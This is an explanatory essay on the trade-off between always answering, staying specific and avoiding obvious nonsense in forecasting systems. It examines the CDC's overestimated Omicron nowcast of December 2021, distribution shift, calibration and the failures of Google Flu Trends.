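# Why it is hard to build a model that always gives an answer and never gives obvious nonsense

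## What is being asked of the model

Agencies and companies publish many estimates on a fixed schedule, such as how far a virus variant has spread this week, how likely rain is tomorrow, and how many jobs a country added last month. In December 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published an automated estimate that the Omicron variant made up 73% of new Covid cases. A week later, the agency revised that figure to about 23%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote regular analyses of the pandemic, responded to the first estimate by arguing that it is very hard to build an algorithm that "always produces an answer and never produces obvious nonsense". He added that it is harder still when new conditions distort the data, and that it had been hard even in the much better understood situations he had tried to model.

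The model must always give an answer and never give obvious nonsense. Its answers must also be specific enough to use, and most of the difficulty comes from this unstated demand.

### Three demands, and why any two are easy

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of the patients who come in with a cough next week will test positive for influenza. Over the past ten years, the average for that week was 12%. A program that prints "12%" always gives an answer, and in an ordinary winter nobody will find it ridiculous. But the hospital already had that number, and it is the same in a bad flu year as in a mild one. A program that prints "between 0 and 100%" cannot be wrong, but it gives the hospital no useful information.

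The hospital could instead build a detailed model and withhold its estimate whenever the inputs look odd or the estimate looks unreliable. Every number the hospital publishes would then be specific and plausible, but it would publish nothing in unusual weeks, when it most needs help. It could also publish every estimate the detailed model produces. It would then have a specific number every week, but eventually one would be absurd.

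Any two of the demands are easy to meet together, but meeting all three is hard. Even the easy solutions depend on fairly normal conditions. For example, if 45% of last week's coughing patients had influenza, a forecast of 12% for next week contradicts what everyone on the ward can see.

"Never" is also a stronger word than it looks. MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States*, describe a hub that collects weekly estimates of variant shares from several modelling teams. A team that covers every location supplies daily shares for up to ten groups of variants in 52 places over 42 days, which comes to 21,840 numbers a week. If one number in ten thousand were absurd, that would make about two a week. (In practice they would probably arrive in clumps, because estimates for neighbouring days rest on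 the same data.)

Psychologists have studied the same trade-off in people. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) point out that someone who is unsure can protect their accuracy by withholding the answer or giving a coarser one. In their model, people make the answer coarser until they are confident enough in it, say 80% sure. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, noticed that someone who knows almost nothing about when Disney's *Snow White* first came out would then have to answer with something like "between 1880 and 1970". People mostly don't talk that way. In the experiments, respondents who knew little often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, apparently because a very coarse answer felt unacceptable. When "don't know" was available, they could avoid giving either kind of answer.

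People who receive estimates also tend to prefer precise ones. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe an earlier experiment in which respondents compared two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". The experimenters told them that the correct number was 159, but 90% still preferred "140–150", even though only "50–300" contained it. Yaniv and Foster also note that the reward for being informative comes immediately, while the reward for being accurate comes later, once the truth is known. The experiment suggests why an agency that publishes "somewhere between 5% and 90%" gets little thanks for it, and why people who build forecasting systems tend to rule out vague answers first, although responses to a quiz question don't prove anything about algorithms.

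Language models face the trade-off too, and researchers have developed ways to adjust the balance. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes a method that makes the uncertain parts of a generated text less specific, for instance by giving a decade instead of an exact date. Raising the confidence threshold makes the text more reliable but less detailed. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model on examples from which the researchers had removed just enough low-confidence material to reach a given level of factual accuracy. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of the outputs contained only verified facts, compared with none for the other methods tested. This improves the trade-off between accuracy and detail but does not remove it, and most of the outputs still contained something unverified.

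### What makes an output obvious nonsense

Obvious nonsense here means an output that a competent reader can reject at once because it contradicts things already known. The definition has to refer to the reader's other knowledge because most nonsense, unlike a negative number of patients, is not absurd by itself. For example, a variant could make up 73% of cases, and that figure would be absurd only if it conflicted with other facts, such as the total number of cases.

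An output can be badly wrong without being nonsense in this sense. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that the country had added 147,000 jobs in June 2025. A month later, the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2025) cut the estimate to 14,000, after more employers had sent in their reports and the bureau had recalculated its seasonal adjustments. In September, its *Current Employment Statistics Highlights* (2025) revised the estimate to a loss of 13,000. Readers could not have rejected the original figure on sight, because it looked normal next to the estimate for May, which was 144,000 at the time.

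Conversely, a number can look impossible and be true. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020) gives 3,283,000 new claims for unemployment benefits in the week that ended on 21 March 2020. There had been 282,000 the week before, and the previous record was 695,000, in October 1982. The department's seasonal factors had implied a fall of about 1% in the unadjusted count that week, but it rose by 1,053%. The figure looked preposterous compared with past claims, but it made sense given what every reader knew about the pandemic and the layoffs in hotels and restaurants.

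A program that compares each new number with past numbers would have accepted the June jobs figure and might well have rejected the claims figure. How far a number is from past values is a poor measure of whether it is absurd. Readers judge a number by whether it fits with everything else they know, and most of that knowledge never enters the system as data. Readers can also be wrong about what they know, so their sense of what is obvious nonsense is not fully reliable.

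### Distribution shift

Whether a model's output will match the world depends a great deal on whether the world still resembles the one in which the model was fitted. A fitted model is a relation between inputs, x, and an outcome, y, with its constants tuned to past examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model is fitted and those in which it is used. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define it as a difference in the joint distribution P(x, y), which is how often each combination of input and outcome occurs. They found half a dozen names for the same idea in the literature, and they distinguish three common kinds of shift.

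In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes while P(y | x), the probability of each outcome given the inputs, stays the same. Suppose a bank fits a fraud detector mostly on purchases in shops, and then its customers start buying online. A given pattern of spending is as suspicious as before, but the bank had few examples of many of the patterns it now sees. This would do no harm if the fitted relation were correct for all inputs, but usually it is a good approximation only for inputs like those in the training data.

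In prior probability shift, also known as label shift, the frequency of outcomes, P(y), changes while P(x | y) stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, which raises the chance that a patient with certain symptoms has the disease. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of people with a disease cough, and 10% of people without it. When 1% of the population has the disease, about 6% of those who cough have it. When 20% of the population has it, the proportion is 60%. A diagnostic model fitted at the lower rate would now underestimate a coughing patient's risk by a factor of about ten, even though the disease produces the same symptoms as before.

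In concept shift, the relation between the inputs and the correct answer changes. Loss of smell was a well-known sign of Covid until Omicron arrived. *Symptom prevalence, duration, and risk of hospital admission* matched 4,990 vaccinated app users who fell ill while the Delta variant was dominant with 4,990 who fell ill under Omicron. *A Comprehensive Review of COVID-19-Related Olfactory Deficiency* reports that the proportion who lost their sense of smell dropped from 52.7% to 16.7%. A screening rule built on that symptom would have caught about half of such cases under Delta but only a sixth under Omicron.

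Concept shift is the hardest of these to handle, according to Moreno-Torres and colleagues. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts students' answers, explains that it is hard because P(y | x) is exactly what such a model estimates.

The kinds are not fully separate. In the coughing example, P(y | x) went from 6% to 60% only because the number of ill people changed. Each kind is defined by the part that stays stable, which depends on what causes what. Moreno-Torres and colleagues therefore treat problems in which the inputs cause the outcome (fraud, in their example) separately from those in which the outcome causes the inputs (a disease and its symptoms).

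Researchers disagree about how often several pieces change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such mixtures were rarer than changes to a single piece, and too hard to solve at the time. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) says mixtures are more common than not in healthcare. For epidemics, the later view seems clearly closer to the truth. Omicron changed how many people were infected and which symptoms they had within the same few weeks, and a correction designed for one of those changes would not have dealt with the other.

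### Nowcasts, prediction intervals and calibration

A nowcast is a model's estimate of the present or very recent past, made before the full data have arrived. In economics, as *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) explains, the word often means an estimate of growth in the current quarter, and in meteorology a forecast over a very short time. In epidemiology, the usual problem is that people are already infected but the records have not come in. The hub that MacArthur and colleagues describe asks for estimates from 31 days before the nowcast date to 10 days after it, and data for the last week or two before that date rarely exist yet. Laboratories keep sending in sequences from those days for weeks, so the hub waits 90 days before it scores anyone. Late records that change the data for days already reported are called backfill. A nowcast for today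 is therefore partly an extrapolation beyond the range of the data used to fit the model, even though charts often show it next to real measurements.

A careful forecaster gives a prediction interval with each forecast, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. That probability is accurate only if the model's assumptions hold. People are bad at producing such ranges unaided. When Yaniv and Foster asked 43 respondents for 95% intervals on general-knowledge questions, the intervals contained the correct answer 43% of the time, and the median respondent's intervals would have needed to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%.

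A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is the usual test of an honest forecast, but it is weaker than it sounds. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with a simulation. In each round, the simulation draws a number μ from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues the second curve as its forecast. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2.

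The standard check finds the probability that each forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. Over many rounds, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 10,000 rounds, the climatological forecaster passes as well as the ideal one. It is the mathematical version of the hospital's "12%" program. It lacks sharpness, which is the concentration of the forecast. Its 90% intervals are 4.65 units wide, while the ideal forecaster's are 3.29. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

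That principle covers usefulness and honesty only on average, so it doesn't rule out an absurd answer on a particular day. The same simulation includes a forecaster who hands each round at random to one of three assistants: one always forecasts half a unit too high, one always forecasts half a unit too low, and one gives forecasts that are too spread out. Every forecast is wrong, but the check still comes out almost perfectly even. Similarly, a set of 95% intervals can be perfectly calibrated even if the one interval in twenty that misses is wildly wrong.

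### The parts of a forecasting system

The results the public sees have usually gone through several stages, and the model is only one of them. The data come in first, with delays and gaps, and somebody has to decide what to count. In the variant hub, a program does this early each Monday. It selects up to nine variants that made up at least 1% of US sequences in any of the last three full weeks, and groups everything rarer as "other". MacArthur and colleagues wanted this step to run without human intervention. The "other" group allows a coarse answer for rare variants, because they are still counted but nobody has to estimate each one separately.

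The data then go into the fitted model. Its builders normally compare it with a baseline, a deliberately simple model that a more elaborate one should beat but often doesn't. In the hub's first season, from October 2024 to June 2025, the baseline only pooled sequences from across the country, and most of the five individual models did about as well as it did or slightly worse.

Limits on the output come next, and they block or alter values outside set bounds, such as a share above 100% or an implausibly large jump since last week. The rules for declining to answer come after those limits. Withholding an output in a particular case is called abstention, and it lowers the answer rate, the share of cases in which the system gives an answer. Many systems avoid a blank by using a fallback rule, which automatically puts out something else, such as last week's figure or a long-run average, when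 the normal inputs are missing or rejected. The answer rate then stays at 100%, but the reader may be looking at an outdated number without knowing it.

Finally, if there is time, a person looks at the result before it goes out. Unlike the earlier stages, that person can compare it with facts that nobody entered into the system.

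## How the CDC's model arrived at 73 percent Omicron

On 20 December 2021, the CDC published its 73% estimate for the week ending 18 December. Michigan Public's *Omicron is now the dominant COVID strain in the U.S* (2021) reported the figure that night, along with an estimate of 12.6% for the week before. Laboratories took a median of 15 days to turn a swab into a usable genome sequence, so the CDC had very few sequences from the latest week and projected the 73% almost entirely from older samples.

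### From a positive test to a weighted share

A PCR test detects the virus but does not normally identify the variant. To identify the variant, a laboratory has to sequence the virus's genome, and American laboratories did this for only a small fraction of positive samples. *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants Circulating in the United States* (Paul, France and colleagues, 2021) reports a fraction of 3.1% for two weeks in April 2021.

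*Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, by Lambrou, Shirk and colleagues, describes the system as it stood when Omicron arrived. It received about 35,000 sequences a week. Commercial laboratories under contract to the CDC supplied 88% of the sequences that the agency used, and a national programme run with public health laboratories supplied 2%. The rest came from public databases, where laboratories had tagged them as randomly chosen. The commercial laboratories were also supposed to send random samples, and the rest of the calculation depends heavily on those samples being random.

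Even random samples can mislead if some states sequence more than others, so the CDC gave each sequence a weight, an estimate of how many infections it represents. Paul and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the number of positive tests per sequence by the estimated number of infections per positive test. In an invented example, two states each have 10,000 positive tests and 30,000 infections. The first sequences 100 samples, so each represents 300 infections, while the second sequences 1,000, so each represents 30. Without weights, the second state would count ten times as much as the first, even though their epidemics were the same size.

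The CDC also trimmed the weights, capping the largest 1% and spreading the excess over the other sequences, so that a few samples from a place with little sequencing could not swing the national figure. Trimming does not help if hundreds of ordinary samples are all biased in the same direction.

The CDC published the weighted shares directly for older weeks. For the latest two weeks, it fitted a regression to 21 weeks of weighted data and took its estimates from the fitted curve. By this description, the 12.6% and 73.2% figures were both projections, although only the 73.2% got much attention.

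### A straight line in log-odds

The regression starts from a simple idea about two competing variants. Suppose that Delta cases grow at a steady daily rate r and Omicron cases at a steady rate s. If there are D Delta cases and M Omicron cases on day 0, then on day t there are D·exp(rt) and M·exp(st). The ratio of Omicron to Delta cases is therefore (M/D)·exp((s − r)t). If p is Omicron's share, this ratio is p/(1 − p), the odds of Omicron, and its natural logarithm is a straight line:

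log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bt

Here a is log(M/D), which fixes the starting level, and b is s − r, Omicron's growth advantage. The odds double every log(2)/b days. On a chart of shares, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply through 50% and flattens as it approaches 100%.

With more than two variants, the model becomes a multinomial logistic regression. Each variant v has its own constants, aᵥ and bᵥ, and its share is exp(aᵥ + bᵥt) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the variants. The shares can never be negative, and they always add up to 100%. These built-in limits did not rule out the 73% estimate in December 2021, because 73% is a possible share.

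The straight line itself was a reasonable choice. *Early Introduction and Rise of the Omicron* followed 1,606 cases at three Massachusetts universities from 2 to 21 December, as Omicron's share rose from 0% to 91% along the S-shaped curve that the formula predicts.

An error in the slope distorts the projection much more when a variant spreads fast. When Paul and colleagues used the nowcast in spring 2021, the Alpha variant had just risen from 59.5% in one two-week period to 66.0% in the next, and the model projected 72.4% for the one after that. Each step multiplied the odds by about 1.3. A slope 30% too steep would have given about 74%, and the difference would have been hard to notice. Lambrou and colleagues later estimated that Omicron's odds doubled about every 3.2 days, which is a roughly twentyfold increase in two weeks. At that rate, a variant that starts at 1% reaches 17% after two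 weeks, but a model with a slope 30% too steep would project 34%.

The 21 weeks of data also contained little information about Omicron. Delta had made up more than 95% of infections since the end of July, and the first report of an Omicron case in the US came on 1 December. Most of the 21 weeks could therefore help the model estimate how common Delta had been, but not how fast Omicron was growing. The model had to estimate Omicron's growth mainly from samples taken in early December. With a median delay of 15 days, only about half of the samples taken on 5 December would have been available by the 20th.

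### What the published numbers imply

The CDC revised its weekly estimates several times. In its weekly review of 17 December, the CDC (2021) projected that Omicron had made up 2.9% of infections in the week ending 11 December. Three days later, it raised this to 12.6% after analysing more samples, according to Associated Press' *Omicron sweeps across nation, now 73% of new US COVID cases* (2021). On 28 December, it cut its estimate for the week ending 18 December from 73.2% to 22.5% and gave a first estimate of 58.6% for the week ending 25 December, according to Anchorage Daily News' *CDC pares omicron estimate to a still-dominant 59% of new U.S. cases*. By 4 January, it had raised the 58.6% to 77%, The Washington Times (2022) reports. *Analysis of distribution characteristics of COVID-19 in America*, which used the CDC's later tracking data, gives 40.64% for the week ending 18 December.

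| Week ending | Estimate on 17 December | Estimate on 20 December | Estimate on 28 December | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December | 2.9% | 12.6% | – | – |
| 18 December | – | 73.2% | 22.5% | 40.6% |
| 25 December | – | – | 58.6% | 77% |

A share of 12.6% means odds of 0.126/0.874, or about 0.144, and a share of 73.2% means odds of 0.732/0.268, or about 2.73. The odds had supposedly grown by a factor of 19 in seven days. That is a little over four doublings, which implies a doubling time of about 1.65 days. Lambrou and colleagues estimated doubling times of 7.2 days for Delta and 11 days for Alpha.

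The figures of 28 December imply much slower growth. Going from 22.5% to 58.6% in a week multiplies the odds by 4.9, a doubling time of about 3.1 days. This is close to Lambrou and colleagues' estimate of 3.2 days (95% interval 3.1 to 3.4). The slope behind the 73% was therefore nearly twice as steep as it should have been.

If Omicron made up 12.6% of infections in the week ending 11 December, then with a doubling time of 3.2 days, the odds would have grown by a factor of 4.6 over the following week, and the share would have reached about 40%. That almost exactly matches the later estimate, though this may be partly luck, because the 12.6% was also a projection.

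The steep slope fit the numbers available on 20 December. The Associated Press gives the CDC's figure for the week ending 4 December as 0.4%. A straight line in log-odds through 0.4% and then 12.6% a week later reaches 84% the week after that, which is higher than the CDC's estimate of 73%. The problem was probably in the data, which contained too much Omicron.

### Why the newest sequences contained too much Omicron

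PCR tests look for several short stretches of the viral genome. Some tests look for a stretch of the S gene that had mutated so much in Omicron that they could not recognise it. An Omicron sample would therefore test positive for the other stretches and negative for that one, a result laboratories call S-gene target failure. Popular Science's *Why it’s so hard to make quick, accurate estimates* points out that this does not prove a sample is Omicron, because a few other variants have the same signature. But Alpha, the best known of them, had almost disappeared from the US by then, so laboratories could pick out probable Omicron samples from the test result before anyone had sequenced them.

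This was very useful for finding the first American cases, but it made the samples less representative. If laboratories sequence a larger proportion of the probable Omicron samples than of the others, Omicron will stay over-represented unless somebody corrects the weights. If they sequence the same samples as before but start with the probable Omicron ones, Omicron will be over-represented only in the newest data. For example, suppose 1,000 samples from one day include 100 of Omicron. Ten days later, the laboratories have finished 80 of the Omicron samples and 300 of the other 900, so Omicron appears to make up 21% of cases. Once the backfill is complete, its share falls to 10%.

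A bias that affects only the newest data is especially harmful to a projection, because it changes the slope. Suppose Omicron's true share rises from 1% to 4.4% in a week, a doubling time of 3.2 days, and reaches 17% the week after. If biased sequencing triples the apparent odds in both weeks of data, the line moves up but keeps its slope, and the projection for the third week is 39%. If the bias triples the odds only in the second week, the line is also too steep, and the projection is 65%.

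The bias in December 2021 may have been smaller. In this two-point example, doubling the apparent odds in the latest week of data multiplies the projected odds by four. The odds implied by 73.2% are also about four times those implied by the later estimate of 40.6%. The CDC's regression used many more than two points, so the example shows only that a moderate bias could have produced an error of this size.

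The CDC knew that S-gene target failure could distort its estimates, and it had built a correction into the weights. In the version Paul and colleagues describe, the CDC corrected for one laboratory that had sent in too many samples with the failure and assumed that no other laboratory had a sampling bias. Lambrou and colleagues list an adjustment for "known oversampling" among the methods used in the Omicron period. Such an adjustment works when the agency knows which laboratories are choosing samples selectively, but it would probably miss selective sampling that many health departments had adopted within a few weeks.

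Krista Queen, who ran Covid sequencing at Louisiana State University Health Shreveport, told Popular Science that health departments in Louisiana and across the country were prioritising samples with S-gene target failure in early December, and that this was one reason for the CDC's revision. Queen was well placed to know about Louisiana, but her claim about the national estimate was an outsider's inference.

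The CDC's explanations were more limited. On the day of the revision, a spokesperson said the agency had lowered its estimate because of additional data, the Anchorage Daily News reported. Spokesperson Jasmine Reed also said the prediction interval had been wide, partly because Omicron was increasing so fast, according to the Miami Herald. Lambrou and colleagues later wrote that prioritising samples with S-gene target failure or from international travellers might have biased the estimates, but they did not say that this had caused the 73% figure.

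None of this explains why the early data contained so much Omicron, and Queen's account still seems the most likely. The speed of the correction suggests that the order of sequencing mattered a lot. If laboratories had simply sequenced too many Omicron samples, the excess would have stayed in the data, but a week of late results lowered the estimate by 50 points.

Popular Science also mentions a bias in who gets tested. Vaccinated people were more likely to catch Omicron than Delta, and some data suggested that they were also more likely to get tested. The CDC's weights adjusted for how many infections went untested in a given place and week, but not for the possibility that people with one variant got tested more often than people with the other.

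### The revision was wrong too

The CDC published a 95% prediction interval with the 73.2% estimate. The interval ran from 34% to 94.9%, according to a post by the Politico reporter David Lim that The Daily Wire reproduced. The revised estimate of 22.5% was well below that range. Lim also gave intervals of 15.4% to 31.5% for the revised estimate and 41.5% to 74% for the new estimate of 58.6%. Audacy reported the same bounds for the 58.6% estimate, which is some evidence that Lim copied the numbers correctly.

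However, the later estimate of 40.6% is inside the CDC's original, very wide interval but outside the narrow one that replaced it. The interval for Christmas week also missed, because the later figure of 77% was above its upper bound. Three intervals are too few to show much about how the model performed in general, but two misses out of three is a bad result for intervals that should miss one time in twenty.

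Case counts give a rough check on the true share that week. Bedford (2022), in *#COVID19 pandemic*, estimated that the US had about 35,000 Omicron cases a day on 14 December. The CDC's average for all cases was about 122,000 a day, which would make Omicron's share about 29%. This is between the revised estimate and the later one, and far below 73%.

The revision mostly corrected the slope. The revised estimates rose from 22.5% to 58.6% in a week, which implies a doubling time of about 3.1 days, the same as going from 40.6% to 77%. But the revised line was too low by almost four days of growth, while the original estimate of 73.2% was about six days too early. O'Connor, a researcher who was tracking cases in Wisconsin, suspected something like this at the time, and HealthDay quotes him as saying that the number was less of a problem than "the timing to get there".

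By this measure, the CDC would have done worse without the model. Its last measured share, for the week ending 4 December, was under 1%. If the CDC had published that as the current figure, it would have been off by about 40 percentage points, compared with 33 for the 73.2% estimate. But the 73.2% was much easier to recognize as wrong, because total cases had barely risen, while a share under 1% would have looked sensible for a new variant. A rule that replaced the implausible estimate with the last measured share would have made the published figure more plausible but less accurate.

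The six-day difference mattered for decisions that depended on the date, and some hospitals had already stopped giving certain antibody treatments. It hardly affected the question of whether Omicron would soon displace Delta, since the CDC (2022) estimated Omicron's share at 95.4% for the week ending 1 January.

### How such models have done since

Something similar happened a year later with XBB.1.5, a descendant of Omicron. CDC's *COVID Data Tracker Weekly Review* (2023) explains that the agency first showed XBB.1.5 separately when its weighted share had reached about 4%, in data from the week of 10 December 2022. The nowcast for the end of December was 41%, with an interval of 23% to 61%. A week later, after more data had arrived, including some delayed by the holidays, the CDC cut this estimate to 18%, with an interval of 9% to 33%. The revised estimate was again outside the original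 interval. The nowcast had a large error even though the agency had waited until the variant was fairly well established before showing it.

Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024) tested this kind of regression more systematically in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*. They reconstructed the data available in eight countries on the 1st and 15th of every month in 2022, ran the models on each snapshot, and compared the results with the shares later calculated from more complete data.

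For the US, the multinomial regression's estimates for the day of the snapshot had a median error of 0.4 percentage points and a mean error of 2.3. For 30 days ahead, the median error was 0.7 points and the mean was 6.3. The means are so far above the medians because most errors were tiny and a few were very large. Many of the tiny errors probably come from easy cases, such as estimating the share of a variant that has almost died out.

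New variants seem to account for a disproportionate share of the large errors. Abousamra and colleagues found that a variant's estimated growth advantage usually changed sharply in the first one to three weeks after it emerged and then stabilized. The CDC's 73% estimate came from that early period in Omicron's rise. The 2022 test did not include that period, because Omicron had nearly replaced Delta by the first snapshot, on 1 January.

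Abousamra and colleagues' scoring may also make the large errors look smaller, because it averages the error over all the variants in the data, including those with almost no cases. The CDC's estimate for the week ending 18 December was about 33 points too high for Omicron and about as much too low for Delta. If the data had also included five variants with almost no cases, the average error would have been about 9 points.

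The regression still did better than carrying forward the average of the last seven days with data. In the US, that average had a mean error of 5.1 points for the day of the snapshot, more than twice the regression's. This is a good reason to use the regression in a system that must publish something every week, even though the regression is sometimes badly wrong.

The 95% intervals did worse, containing the observed result less than half the time in the countries that sequenced the most, such as the US and the UK. Abousamra and colleagues suspect that the counts vary more than the models assume, and that a variant's growth advantage changes as the variant evolves. If a model treats every sequence as an independent random draw, its intervals narrow as sequences are added, even if many of them come from the same outbreak or the same batch of prioritised samples.

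More sequencing would not have helped much with this. When Abousamra and colleagues randomly discarded sequences from the British and Danish data, they found that forecast accuracy barely improved beyond 1,000 sequences a week, and that 200 a week was nearly as good. The CDC was receiving about 35,000 a week in the second half of 2021, but it lacked a representative sample from the previous two weeks.

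MacArthur and colleagues evaluated the variant hub's first season, 2024–25, by which time a shortage of data had become a problem too. Between September 2024 and mid-June 2025, California contributed 9,220 sequences, while Idaho, Maine and Nebraska contributed one each. When the teams submitted their estimates, fewer than one in ten of the days that the hub could have scored had any sequences available.

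The hub's pooled baseline is again a straight-line model in log-odds, fitted to 50 days of data, and it makes the same forecast for every state. Of the three models that covered all the states, the University of Massachusetts model, which let the lines differ between states, did best outside California. It effectively tied with the baseline there, with 1.003 times the baseline's error for single best estimates and 0.99 times for full probability forecasts. A neural network from Los Alamos National Laboratory did consistently worse than the baseline, although its designers had built it for forecasts more than two weeks ahead.

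In California, two models from the state's health department did slightly better than the baseline, with errors 0.98 and 0.99 times as large. Both left out the sequences reported in the 30 days before the nowcast. This reduced the bias from reporting delays, which probably affected the CDC's estimate in 2021, but it also meant ignoring the newest evidence. It is hard to tell how much it helped, because the department also had more sequences than the other teams and got them sooner.

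The newest sequences can be misleading. In the hub's data for 19 February 2025, which covered the sequences available that day, variant 25A had jumped from less than 25% to 50% in the US outside California in the last week with any data. When MacArthur and colleagues looked at the same weeks after the late sequences had arrived, 25A had risen gradually. In California, the last week with data contained a single sequence, which belonged to a different variant, so several common variants appeared to have collapsed.

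MacArthur and colleagues compared the estimates made that day with the final data for California, Illinois and Minnesota. The baseline and one other model had overestimated 25A's share, and on most dates the observed share was below their 90% intervals. This is the same kind of error as in December 2021, but MacArthur and colleagues do not report that anyone had prioritised 25A samples. With so few recent sequences, chance and uneven delays may be enough to cause it.

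The models tended to do worst when 25A began to rise and to improve as it became common. Their errors had no consistent direction, so subtracting a fixed amount from the estimate for every fast-growing variant would not have corrected them. The baseline has also done worse in more recent nowcasts, and MacArthur and colleagues suggest that it may be overreacting to unusual national data. Pooling the whole country's sequences keeps Idaho's estimate from depending only on Idaho's one sequence, but when the national data are misleading, every state's estimate is wrong in the same way.

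## When new conditions distort the data or remove them

The CDC's sequences were direct observations of the virus, even if the newest ones were unrepresentative. Many systems instead rely on a proxy, a quantity that is quick to measure and has moved with the target in the past. New conditions can break that connection without causing any gap or error in the data, so the program keeps running as usual. New conditions can also stop the data from arriving, and a fallback rule may then fill the gap with a number that nobody measured.

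### How Google estimated flu from searches

A network of American doctors tells the CDC each week what proportion of their patients have a flu-like illness, and the CDC publishes the results one to two weeks later. In November 2008, Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate the same proportion with a delay of about a day.

Google's engineers started with the 50 million most common search queries in the US and counted how often people had typed each one in each week since 2003. They divided each count by the total number of searches, because Google use varied and was growing. Then they tested every query separately by fitting a straight line between its log-odds and the log-odds of a flu-like doctor's visit. They did this in nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models, and ranked the queries by how well their predictions matched weeks they had held back.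 Pooling the 45 best queries gave the most accurate results, and their combined share of searches became the model's only input.

The ranking did not depend on what a query meant. "High school basketball" came in the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with the flu season, though it did not make the final 45. The engineers had 50 million candidate queries and 1,152 data points (128 weeks in each of nine regions), so many queries could fit well by chance, or just because people typed them in winter.

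The engineers then tested the model on 42 weeks of new data from 2007 and 2008, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But the test period contained only one ordinary flu season, so a model that had partly learned to detect winter would also have matched those figures closely.

### The 2009 pandemic

A new H1N1 influenza virus, known as swine flu, reached the US in the spring of 2009. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, added up the visits for flu-like illness above the normal seasonal level during this first wave and found that Flu Trends had picked up about 3% of them. At the peak, 2.7% of visits to doctors who report to the CDC were for flu-like illness, while the highest Flu Trends estimate was 1.5%. That estimate was normal for the time of year, so nobody could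 have rejected it on sight.

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a joint study by Google and the CDC, examined the searches that the model counted. Almost half were about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and only 8% were about flu symptoms. In earlier seasons this mix had made no difference, because both kinds of search rose and fell with doctors' visits. During the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the visits, but searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia were much lower than expected from the number of visits.

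Cook and colleagues could not establish exactly why. People may use different words when they fall ill in summer. They may also have gone to the doctor with milder illness than usual, which would have raised the CDC's figure without raising the number of searches about pneumonia. The model could not use "swine flu", one of the most obvious new queries, because it had no past correlation with flu seasons.

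Google launched a rebuilt model in September 2009 with about 160 queries, most of them about symptoms. Its correlation with the CDC's figures for the spring wave was 0.95, compared with 0.29 for the original. But the engineers had used the spring wave to build it, so the higher correlation is weak evidence of how it would handle another unexpected change. Olson and colleagues found that the original model's estimates accounted for 91% of the week-to-week variation in the national figures during the period used to build it, and 64% afterwards. For the rebuilt model, the proportion fell from 94% to 73%.

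### A hundred weeks out of 108

The rebuilt model erred in the other direction, overestimating flu-like illness in 100 of 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account of the problem by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, gives the worst case as the week that began on 13 January 2013. Flu Trends put flu-like illness at 10.56% of doctors' visits that week, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%.

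That estimate was close to obvious nonsense, because the CDC's figure had reached only 7.7% even at the height of the pandemic in autumn 2009. But the season was severe, and New York state had just declared a public health emergency, so a reader who followed the news might have found a record figure believable.

Copeland and colleagues at Google also concluded that heavy media coverage had led worried people to search for flu even though they were not ill. Google had anticipated this and built "spike detectors", which compared the latest count for each query with its past variation and removed sudden jumps. The engineers had known since 2008 that most jumps caused by news lasted three to seven days. They had designed the detectors for those jumps, but in 2012–13 the extra searches lasted all season.

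Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, doubted that the media were the main cause. Flu Trends was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, well before the coverage that Google blamed. They also pointed out that the rebuilt model had coped with the panics over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. (This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the engineers had fitted the rebuilt model to data from those years, including the start of the swine flu panic.)

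In an earlier article, Lazer and colleagues had proposed Google's search engine itself as another cause. In June 2011, Google announced that it had started to suggest additional search terms alongside its results. By February 2012, it also showed possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or a cough. Someone who typed "fever" might now see a suggestion about flu treatments and click on it, adding a flu-related search they would not have made in 2010. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the errors in Flu Trends.

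If this is right, one team at Google was changing the data that another team's model depended on, even though each new feature worked as intended. The timing fits, because the long run of overestimates began about two months after the first announcement. But the evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the full list of queries, so outsiders could not check whether the features had affected them. It had a reason to keep the list secret, because searches for one of the queries rose immediately after a newspaper printed it in 2008. Both explanations are probably partly true, with the search engine causing the persistent bias and the media causing much of the peak in January 2013.

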